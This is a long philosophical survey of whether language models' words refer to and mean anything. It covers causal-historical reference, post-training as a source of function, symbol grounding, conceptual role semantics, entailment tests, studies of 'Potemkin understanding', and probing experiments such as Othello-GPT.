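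When reference is this easy to achieve, it does little to make advice trustworthy. A neighbour who recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, which releases toxic chlorine gas, is still referring to bleach.

#### Does passing on a name take an intention?

Kripke's theory also requires speakers who pick up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If someone hears about Napoleon and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark, the chain linking the name to the emperor breaks. If passing on reference requires such an intention, and models have none, the chain ends with the text they learned from.

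In one reply that Millière and Buckner describe, Koch argues that a model's design replaces the intention Kripke required. Kripke needed the intention to keep later uses of a word continuous with earlier ones. On Koch's view, developers secure the same continuity, at least for proper names and for natural kinds such as chlorine, by building models to reproduce the patterns of human text. In another reply, Pepp drops the requirement and concludes that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on reference, because people sometimes refer to things involuntarily and children use names competently.

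Koch's reply seems safer because it keeps something that links the uses of a word into a chain. Many words have several chains in the training text. "Mercury" can mean a planet, a metal or a god, and "bleach" can mean the household chlorine product or a milder one based on oxygen. Repeating a word does not determine which chain the new use continues. A person's intention normally determines this, but for a model the surrounding text has to, through what the model has learned about the word's different uses.

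### Names that nobody used before

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models with libraries. A library of chemistry books contains meaningful text, but the library doesn't mean anything by it. On their view, which they call bibliotechnism, a model is likewise a cultural technology, and its sentences get their meaning from the human writing it was trained on.

They also note that models coin names, which is a problem for this view. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to draw a house out of keyboard characters. The chatbot calls an odd bump on the roof "the snorp" and keeps using that name while the user asks for changes. Nobody had used the word for that bump before, so no chain leads back to an earlier human use. Introducing a name seems to require intending to call the thing by that word, but the comparison with libraries was supposed to avoid attributing intentions to models.

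Lederman and Mahowald respond by adding an interpretationist theory of mind, under which a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most tractable way to explain its behaviour. The chatbot could then intend to name the bump. But this gives up much of the original comparison to a library, since nobody needs to attribute intentions to one. Pepp suggests that coining a name requires only a more primitive ability to have a particular thing in mind, which a model might achieve by processing its input and its own earlier output.

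A deflationary answer is that a model's words can refer to things even if the model intends nothing, just as the file name "IMG_0412" refers to a photograph although the camera that assigned it intends nothing. But the camera's engineers intended it to name files, and nobody designed a chatbot to name parts of roofs. The comparison therefore helps only if training a model to be generally useful can play the same role as the engineers' design.

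### Can training give a model the function of tracking the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's own argument depends on a claim of this kind about training. They take two requirements from theories of how states in animal brains come to be about things. A state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have the function of carrying that information, which it gets if evolution, learning or training kept it because the information was useful. Hearts have the function of pumping blood in the same sense, because evolution kept them for doing so.

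The second requirement makes error possible. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually trigger a certain neural state in a frog, but bees occasionally do too. If evolution kept the state because it helped frogs catch flies, the state is about flies, and a frog that reacts to a bee has made a mistake. If the state were instead about whatever triggers it, it would be about flies-or-bees and could never be wrong.

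Text can meet the information requirement indirectly because people write in response to the world. Most people also learned about enriched uranium from other people's words, and their thoughts are about uranium all the same. The function requirement is harder to meet, since pretraining rewards a model only for matching text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to post-training. In their simplified case, judges see two answers to a question and mark the more accurate one. Developers can then adjust the model with a method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises this loss for each pair:

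L = −log σ(β × [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

The term r is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability before this training. The positive constant β scales the difference between the two answers' r values, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Both r values start at 0, so the loss starts at −log 0.5, or about 0.69. It falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other.

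Suppose the preferred answer says vinegar releases chlorine from bleach and the rejected one says the mixture is harmless. Training strengthens the internal states that help the model produce the accurate answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states acquire the function of tracking facts about chemicals, so a false answer becomes a misrepresentation and not merely an unlikely string. A model can have such states even if it is often wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on helpfulness and harmlessness works similarly, because whether advice helps or harms someone depends on more than its wording.

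More tentatively, they argue that pretraining can sometimes create such functions too. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a network may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. They expect this only in limited domains, most plausibly those with strict rules, such as board games.

#### What the judges' choices select for

The formula also shows the argument's weakest point, which is that the world enters the formula only through a judge's choice between two texts. Judges can choose only what seems accurate to them, so when they share a misconception, training strengthens states that track it. It is then unclear whether those states have the function of tracking the facts or the judges' approval, just as it is unclear whether the frog's state is about flies or about flies-or-bees.

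A defender can answer that developers ask the judges for accuracy, so a judge's error is a failure of the process, like the frog's reaction to a bee. This is convincing for chlorine, since any judge can look up the chemistry, but less so for advice that nobody checks, where training may reliably select only for approval.

Other critics think post-training changes too little to create meaning. Schüle (2024) argues in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that it mostly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations, and hence its core semantic abilities, largely unchanged. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure", which is not the reason models are so impressive, could determine whether their words are about anything.

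Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to Grindrod that being impressive is separate from having states that are about things, because simple animals have such states and a complex system could produce impressive output without them. This does not answer Schüle, because if post-training leaves the internal states alone, it is harder to say that post-training selected them. However, selection can preserve existing states as well as build new ones. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe states that persist through further training because they carry useful information. On that reading, a state formed in pretraining could gain a new function without changing much.

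#### The accidental copy

Suppose someone sets a new network's weights at random and, by chance, they all match those of a fully trained chatbot. The two networks would assign the same probabilities to every answer, so the copy would warn people about mixing bleach and vinegar just as reliably. But on this account function depends on history, and the copy has no training history, so its words refer to nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this strange consequence.

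The copy would give equally good advice and be equally able to notice when its advice is bad, so reference in this sense cannot explain either ability. This is consistent with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that the quality of a model's outputs is independent of their meaningfulness.

### Images and bodies

On the same account, a model does not need a camera or a robot body for its words to refer to things, because a model trained only on text can meet both requirements through post-training. Having a camera or a body is also not enough, because the model's training may not have selected states for tracking things in the world.

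CLIP, a model from 2021, was trained to give pictures and their captions similar vectors, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. It connects the word "dog" with pictures of dogs, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states have the function of tracking dogs, because its training had no standard of success beyond matching pictures with captions. SayCan, a system from 2022, used a language model to break spoken or written instructions into steps that a robot could carry out. Its developers didn't train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded. The model's weights would have stayed the same even if the robot had failed every time, so the robot's body added nothing to what the model's words referred to.

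The verdict on SayCan is more convincing than the one on CLIP. People who write captions can usually see what is in the picture, whereas people who rate a chatbot's answers often have only the text in front of them. If ratings can connect a model's states with facts about chlorine, it is hard to see why captions could not connect CLIP's states with dogs. Factual accuracy is a more explicit standard than a matching caption, but both come from human judgement.

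Some newer systems avoid this difficulty because their training links perception, movement and success. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which some internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that work. A commenter on their post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that the simple controllers that keep machinery at a set temperature or speed also have internal states that engineers tune until they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the comparison, as they already allow that quite simple living things have meaningful internal states, but it shows how modest their claim is.

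### Living off human grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, an ideally informed person consults reliable text and interprets it. On the model's route, someone types a prompt, the model produces an output, and a person interprets that. For a person in situation h, the routes lead to two sets of claims, P_human(h) and P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if:

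P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

An answer is sound if every claim a person takes from it is one that an ideal reader could have drawn from reliable sources. A hallucination is a claim that fails this test, such as the claim that mixing bleach with vinegar makes a safer cleaner. A sound answer can still be false, because the sources can be wrong.

The standard is stricter when a prompt is ambiguous. Suppose two people ask "Can I use bleach on my tiles now?" and one of them has just scrubbed the tiles with vinegar. The model receives the same words from both, so it can safely make only claims that hold for both. In the notation above, its claims must lie in the intersection of P_human(h) across all the situations that could have produced the prompt. "Not until you have rinsed off any acidic cleaner" meets this standard, but "yes" doesn't because it is wrong for the person who used vinegar.

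People are also connected to the world through experience, and models lack that connection. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models exploit content that people have already grounded, and that the models' apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience and practices. They also regard hallucinations as intrinsic to the models' architecture rather than as bugs.

The formal comparison supports these conclusions less than it might appear to. Its ideal human gets the claims in P_human(h) from reading text, and its definition of a hallucination doesn't involve experience. The definition also allows a model to be sound in every situation, so how often models hallucinate has to be measured. The framework does make clear that the model depends on human authors, since without them there would be nothing to train it on.

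### Where the two sides disagree

Floridi and colleagues agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière that models trained on text have no direct contact with the world and that human writers supply the connection. Neither side credits models with understanding. They disagree about whether a connection that comes entirely through other people can belong to the model. Floridi and colleagues say it remains human grounding that the model exploits. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that how a state came to be about something doesn't change whose state it is, just as a thought about enriched uranium belongs to the person who has it, even if it came from a book.

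But someone who reads about uranium has handled other metals and knows from experience what "heavy" means, as Harnad's learner knew what a horse looked like. A model trained only on text has no words learned from experience to start from. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence on human mediation is a substantial difference from the biological case. The difference matters little on the causal-historical theory, which doesn't require speakers to have experienced what they talk about, but it is decisive for Harnad. Testing a model's answers can't show which view is right, because a high score is compatible with both.

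Experiments can still show how much a few direct links would add. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews studies that compare vectors learned separately from text, images and brain recordings. In one simulation, a learner knew some pairings of words with images and had to match two new words with two new images. It chose the pairing in which each new word's similarities to the known words best resembled its image's similarities to the known images. It was right roughly 80% of the time with about 21 known pairings and roughly 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. In another study, researchers aligned language and vision models without any known pairings. Their method then sorted images into ten categories with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance.

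These results suggest that the relations among words resemble the relations among things closely enough that a little contact with the world can connect many words to things. Someone with the Chinese–Chinese dictionary might decipher parts of it by looking around, even if nobody pointed out which word went with which thing. But the experiments needed images as well as words, so they do not show that the dictionary alone is enough. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that some of the resemblance may come from the methods that produce the vectors, or from the fact that humans on Earth generated all the data.

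Rhee takes a middle position, that any reference models have is derivative and comes through language. Rhee argues that even for people, it is too simple to think of reference as a link between one word and one thing. Listeners can't inspect what a speaker has in mind when they say "Paris", so they work out whether the speaker means the city in France or the one in Texas from how the speaker uses the word, draws distinctions and responds to correction. Rhee uses the term "referential profile" for the larger pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses behind this. Human writing contains traces of such profiles, and training converts those traces into numerical relations that affect what the model produces.

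On this view, the sceptics are right that models do not perceive or understand, and that whatever reference they have comes from human practice. But the other side is right that borrowed reference can be real, and that it depends on how the model is organised inside as well as on how readers interpret its output. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that, because a model's training is so unlike a human life, its states may have contents that match no human concept. For example, the state behind its word "bleach" might track something broader or narrower than bleach.

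Rhee's account has one requirement about use and another about history, and the accidental copy meets only the first. The copy would distinguish chlorine bleach from oxygen bleach and respond to corrections exactly as the trained chatbot does, so a listener would have good reason to think it was referring to bleach. But it inherited nothing from human practice. Someone who thinks the copy's warning would still mean something must therefore hold that meaning depends on how a system uses a word, not on where the word came from.

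## Meaning as a word's role in reasoning

Conceptual role semantics is the theory that a word's meaning is the part it plays in reasoning. On this view, someone understands "acid" if they are ready to draw the right inferences with it, such as from "this is vinegar" to "this is an acid", and from there to "keep this away from bleach". A network that acquired a trained chatbot's weights by accident would draw the same inferences as the chatbot, so its words could mean the same even though they have no history. The theory can therefore be used to argue that language models understand their words, without relying on how those words came to refer to things.

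The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* explains the idea with the word "brother". Someone who understands the word will infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". Roles in reasoning belong primarily to sentences, because people draw conclusions from whole claims. A word's meaning is what it regularly contributes to the roles of the sentences that contain it.

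One argument for the theory is that two expressions can refer to the same thing and still lead people to different conclusions. Table salt is sodium chloride, but someone could believe that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does. A person who would never pour vinegar into bleach might pour it into a bottle of bleach labelled "sodium hypochlorite solution". Another argument is that having a concept of something takes more than responding to it. A thermostat responds to heat but cannot conclude anything from the fact that a room is hot. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds that people learn some words only in groups. Students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" by solving problems that involve all of them, not from definitions in simpler terms.

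### Concepts without referents

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, used the theory to answer the octopus argument. They took that argument to assume that reference determines meaning, although Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of communicative intent. Piantadosi and Hill pointed out that many meaningful expressions refer to nothing. Nobody can point to justice or wit, and no perpetual motion machine could exist. San Francisco has no king, yet people can reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio.

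Their main example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but a country could issue stamps made of clear glass, too small to see or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent. People who have never considered these cases can still recognise them as stamps, so familiar referents cannot determine the concept. The cases all share the same role. Somebody pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards gave people a new way to pay, everyone knew at once that they could use the cards to buy stamps.

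A defender of reference can accept all this and say that the role is how speakers pick out what "stamp" refers to. Piantadosi and Hill are close to this view, since they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role that matters more for some words than for others.

They argue that a learner can pick up these roles from text because people's concepts shaped it. Astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them, and a learner might likewise infer the relations among concepts from the sentences those concepts shaped. They also cite experiments on word vectors in which researchers aligned the vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them without starting from any known word pairs. Other researchers have found scales in the vectors that run from small to big and from safe to dangerous.

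On this account, neither a model's architecture nor its training data can show whether its words have meaning, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Meaning also comes in degrees. The word "water" already had meaning before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and the discovery enriched the word's role in reasoning. The octopus likewise lacks the part of the meaning of "coconut" that concerns what coconuts look like, but it has other parts.

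### Objections to the theory

Millière and Buckner think the most critical problem is that the correlations a model learns might only simulate inferential roles. A system can predict the word "fire" after the word "smoke" without inferring that anything is burning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that a model's internal processing does not resemble the kind the theory describes.

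*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) develops the objection with "and", a word for which the theory looks especially strong. Two rules seem to give its whole meaning: from A and B separately, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer either one. The paper argues that a model could always follow these rules and still not mean "and". An AND-gate, a circuit whose output is on only when both its inputs are on, has the same structure, and nobody thinks it means "and". According to the paper, the rules define a logical word only if A and B stand for claims that can be true or false, and a model's sentences express no such claims.

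The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a gate follows one pattern, whereas a model's "and" also interacts with "or", "not", "both" and thousands of other words. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means conjunction only if it combines in the right way with a broader system of symbols, which a lone gate doesn't have. The critic can answer that even a large structure has more than one possible interpretation. That is equally true of patterns of activity in a brain, so the critic needs to say what else gives those patterns their meaning.

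A word's role may include its links to perception and action, as some of the theory's leading proponents held. Millière and Buckner note that in Block's original version, a role mediates between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense. Gilbert Harman also counted relations to things in the world as part of a role, in a paper reproduced in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that even a theory based on inference requires some interaction with the world. By contrast, Rapaport argues against Searle in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* that a symbol's meaning is its role in the complete system of symbols, so syntax is enough for semantics. The case that words have meaning for a model trained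 only on text is much stronger under Rapaport's version than under Block's or Harman's.

A purely internal role also leaves open what would make a sentence true. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and their twin could draw the same inferences with "water" while thinking about different liquids. Jerry Fodor complained that some versions of the theory make the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" resemble instructions for finding that sentence in the New York Public Library, which would lead only to more words. Block describes a two-factor reply, in which an internal role supplies one part of meaning and an external link, perhaps a causal one, supplies reference. A defender of language models could combine learned roles with reference borrowed from human writers. But the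 role would then supply only part of the meaning, and the dispute about borrowed reference would remain.

Another problem is which inferences count towards a word's meaning. If all of them do, as holists about meaning hold, someone who learns that bleach also reacts dangerously with ammonia has changed what they mean by "bleach", and probably no two people mean the same by it. Some holists say similar meanings are enough, though critics reply that comparing two people's inferences already assumes that some of their concepts match. Other philosophers count only a few inferences, a view that *Holism, Mental and Semantic* (Block, 1996) calls molecularism. On this view, "chase" might mean just "try to catch", whatever else a person believes about chasing.

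Mistakes are harder for this view to explain. Suppose a chatbot infers that bleach and vinegar are safe to mix because both are cleaning products. We would ordinarily say it is wrong about bleach, but if "bleach" means whatever the chatbot's inferences make it mean, this inference helps define the word and can't be wrong. The philosopher Robert Brandom avoids the problem by defining a word's role through the inferences speakers ought to draw. People settle which inferences those are by asking each other for reasons and holding each other to what they have said. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models only propose moves in this practice, while people decide whether the moves are legitimate. That division is not sharp, because a user can already ask a chatbot for its reasons, point out a contradiction and get a correction.

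Block calls conceptual role semantics a framework rather than a theory because its supporters disagree about which inferences matter and how to set errors aside. Researchers have still tested whether text carries enough information about which statements follow from which, and whether a model that can define a concept can also use it.

### Recovering entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) asked whether the probabilities of a perfect text predictor would contain this relation.

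Their simplest case is a speaker who picks true sentences at random. If x entails y, then y is true whenever x is, so after saying x the speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x. If x does not entail y, there is some situation in which x is true and y is false. In that situation the speaker might repeat x but would never add y. So, writing p(xy) for the probability of x followed by y:

x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

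Real speakers try to be informative. After "I have two cats", someone might well add "One is orange" but would rarely add "I have a cat", which tells the listener nothing new. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore also considered speakers who balance informativeness against brevity, following the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. For these speakers the test is a score:

E(x, y) = [log p(xy) − log p(x$)] − [log p(yy) − log p(y$)]

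The symbol $ marks the end of the text. The first bracket compares adding y after x with stopping after x. The second compares repeating y with stopping after y. A score of zero means that y is as redundant after x as it is after itself, which is the sign of entailment. With invented probabilities, natural logarithms and "I have two cats" as x:

| Second sentence (y) | Probability of adding y after x, divided by that of stopping | Probability of repeating y, divided by that of stopping | Score |
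|---|---|---|---|
| I have a cat | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0 |
| One is orange | 1/20 | 1/1,000 | 3.9 |

Counting sentences in a collection of text is an impractical way to find these probabilities. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that the test would need about 10 billion sentences to work for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence that was not in its training data, but the three researchers suspected that estimates from the networks of the time would not be accurate enough.

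Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, ran the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs that crowd workers had assembled. The score distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, though not perfectly, and it generally worked better with models that were better at predicting text. However, entailed sentences scored higher than the others, although the theory predicted they would score lower. Only some special cases, such as sentences that depended on "and" and "or", fitted the prediction.

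The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's ideal speakers would. Merrill, Wu and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other writing for sentences that already followed from the five sentences before them. For example, one reviewer who had complained about a lemon in a beer then stressed that it was a lemon and not an orange. Such sentences made up between 0.2% and 1.9% of the text, depending on the source, while ideal speakers would produce at most about one in 100,000. About 44% of them were repetitions, and 36% were summaries or conclusions.

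These results support part of Piantadosi and Hill's case, because they show that the probabilities of ordinary text carry information about what follows from what and that models learn some of it. They are weaker evidence that the models draw inferences. The researchers needed labelled pairs to discover whether a high or a low score indicated entailment. Transformers also tend to copy earlier words, which could make an entailed sentence more probable because it reuses them. And a model could learn where people usually state conclusions without being able to reach new ones.

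### Defining a concept and using it

If having a concept means being able to reason with it, a model that has one should be able to both define it and use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining one and when writing one, so a correct definition is good evidence of understanding. If models can define a concept correctly and then misapply it as no person would, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they understand it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

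The study covered seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They did much worse when they had to apply a concept they had just defined correctly:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
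| Writing an example under set constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing a text so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first reported rate, so that a rate of 1 would correspond to guessing, which would get half of those questions right.

They also had each model write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted what it had been asked to write about 32% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was about 2% for both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which are trained to write out their reasoning, so learning from text does not make this kind of incoherence inevitable. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed about half of the editing tasks, so a model can judge its own examples consistently and still apply concepts badly.

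*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. It also criticises the doubled scores and the choice of material on psychological biases, which was 40 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting. (The post halves all three failure rates to undo the doubling, but only the first needed halving.) Its most serious complaint is that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no person would combine right and wrong answers in this way, but support this only with selected examples. Still, the writer doubts that people would do as badly and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

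The findings do not refute conceptual role semantics. Giving a definition is one of the inferences that make up a concept's role, so a model that can define slant rhyme but can't produce a slant rhyme has part of the concept. Being able to define it doesn't show that the model has the rest.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the design to newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, using puzzles in place of ordinary concepts. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The usual test is to apply the rule to a new grid. The models also had to write the rule as a program, tell correct pairs from incorrect ones, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from a result. On 400 public puzzles, the models passed the usual test 63% to 89% of the time,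 but all five extra tests only 21% to 58% of the time. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five extra tests 1% to 8% of the time.

The drop is partly due to five tests giving a model five chances to fail, and partly due to variation between attempts. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. On 20 puzzles that it had passed before, giving it five different tests exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for repeating a single test five times, so repetition alone would have exposed most of these failures. The models also started each test in a new context, so they had to work out the rule again every time, mostly on settings that limited their reasoning.

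Beger and colleagues report cases in which a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong. These cases show that a model can write down the right rule in one context and break it in another. The program and the answer agreed in only 21% of them, but a low rate is expected because a correct program and a wrong answer should nearly always disagree.

### Proofs that nobody had written

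Mathematics provides the strongest evidence on the other side. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies other central conjectures in the field, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle around. A day after the models found the proof, there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the ones before.

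No earlier text contained a proof for the models to copy, and Lean accepts a step only if it follows logically. A system that had learned only which mathematical phrases occur together would be very unlikely to produce a long argument in which every step holds. In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

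The models learned from a huge mathematical literature and from problems with checkable answers. A sceptic may hold this against them, but mathematicians also learn from books and corrected exercises. One can still insist that the proofs mean nothing until a person reads them, but meaning in that sense doesn't help explain how the models found them.

This success is compatible with the failures on grid puzzles. The models and settings differed, and a system that often makes mistakes can still prove a theorem if one attempt succeeds and the system, or a checker, discards the failed ones. But someone who asks whether to mix two cleaning products usually gets one answer and may act on it.

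### Why "safe" is different

In mathematics, axioms and definitions determine which inferences a term permits, and the term may have no role beyond those inferences. Even philosophers who want a word's role to include perception and action could make an exception for "prime number". Adding a premise to a valid proof also never makes it invalid, whereas new information can overturn a conclusion about safety, and no set of axioms lists everything that could do so. "Diluted bleach is safe for mopping this floor" may be reasonable given everything a user has said, but it is false if the user mopped the floor with vinegar a minute ago.

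The role of "safe" also extends beyond sentences. People judge safety partly by what they see and smell, and they normally leave a room they conclude is unsafe. Sinclair argues in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* that the most plausible theory of this kind for moral concepts includes their connections to motivating, desire-like states. "Safe" is not purely a moral word, but its role may well include a similar connection, and proving theorems would not supply it. A model can learn from text to go from "chlorine" to "unsafe" and from "unsafe" to "leave the room", but people's use of the word also involves smelling the gas and wanting to get out.

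## What models represent internally about the world

A chatbot that responds to a mention of chlorine with "leave the room" may represent the gas in the room internally, or it may only have learned that people often write the two phrases together. Its answer would be the same in either case. Researchers can look for a difference inside the network because they can record all its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The network computes these layer by layer, with each layer using the results of the one before.

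### What counts as a representation

Many activations correlate with something in the input, so a correlation alone does not show that the network represents anything. Millière and Buckner give two conditions for representation. Under the information condition, a state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents. Under the use condition, the system must rely on this information, so that altering the state changes the system's behaviour in a way that fits what the state is about. A refrigerator's hum carries information about whether the motor is running, but the hum does not affect how the refrigerator runs, so it meets only the first condition. The refrigerator's temperature sensor meets both, because it carries information about the temperature and its reading switches the motor on and off.

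A representation must also be able to be wrong, as when a frog mistakes a bee for a fly. The two conditions don't determine what would make an internal state correct, but the function the state acquired in training may. Researchers can then check whether errors in a network's output coincide with errors in its internal states.

### Probes and interventions

Millière and Buckner illustrate the method with grammar. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural when it chooses a verb. They can proceed as follows:

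1. Run sentences with labelled subjects through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.
3. Try the probe on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the activations carry the information.
4. Remove the information about number from the activations, leave the rest alone and let the model finish. If its verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was using the information.
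5. Find sentences where the model chose the wrong verb form. If the probe reads "plural" for a singular subject, change the activations to "singular" and see whether the verb comes right.

Steps 4 and 5 are interventions, because researchers change the network's state instead of only reading it. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing information about grammatical number impaired a model's ability to make verbs agree. Step 5 tests for misrepresentation. If it works, that is evidence that an incorrect state caused the error.

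### A board inside a network

Grammar is part of language, so these results do not show that a model represents anything outside language. Board games are a better test because the state of a game is separate from language, and researchers can calculate it exactly.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which can change many times in a game.

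In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. Nothing in the training data mentioned a board, colours or rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained another copy on the rest. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

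They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares. A more flexible, nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% on an untrained network, so the low error rate came mostly from what the trained network had learned.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that earlier linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels. The network records whether each Othello disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". These labels suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

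#### Flipping a square

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues gave it part of a game and adjusted its activations until the probe's reading for one square switched to the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the network made 2.68 errors per case without the adjustment and 0.12 with it, counting both missing and wrong moves. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned which moves were legal on those boards by copying games.

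Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + α × d

Here x is the network's current state, d is the direction the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. Changing the network's representation of a square from "yours" to "mine" cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Changing it from occupied to "empty" cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

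Millière and Buckner define a world model, in a minimal sense, as a representation that preserves the structure of a domain and affects behaviour. Othello-GPT, a small network, has one by that definition. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on the game, including the larger Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

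### The meaning of a program

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for something closer to linguistic meaning. Their programs use five commands, such as "move" and "turnRight", to steer a robot called Karel around a grid. Each training text gave five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final grid. The texts never showed a grid partway through a program. After training on 500,000 programs, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

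While the model wrote, Jin and Rinard probed its activations for the robot's position, the direction it was facing and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe scored 63% and their strongest nonlinear probe 82%. During the second half of training, the probe scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

But the activations may have held only the starting grids and a list of commands, and the probe, which Jin and Rinard trained on the right answers, may have learned to run the commands itself. To test this, they changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turnRight" meant a left turn and "turnLeft" a right turn. In another, every command had a different meaning, so that "turnRight" moved the robot forwards. They reran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to find the new positions in the original activations. If the activations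 held only the grids and commands, the new probes should have learned the new meanings as easily as the first probe learned the old ones.

| Meaning of the commands | Linear probe | Strongest probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| Left and right swapped | 57.3% | 80.6% |
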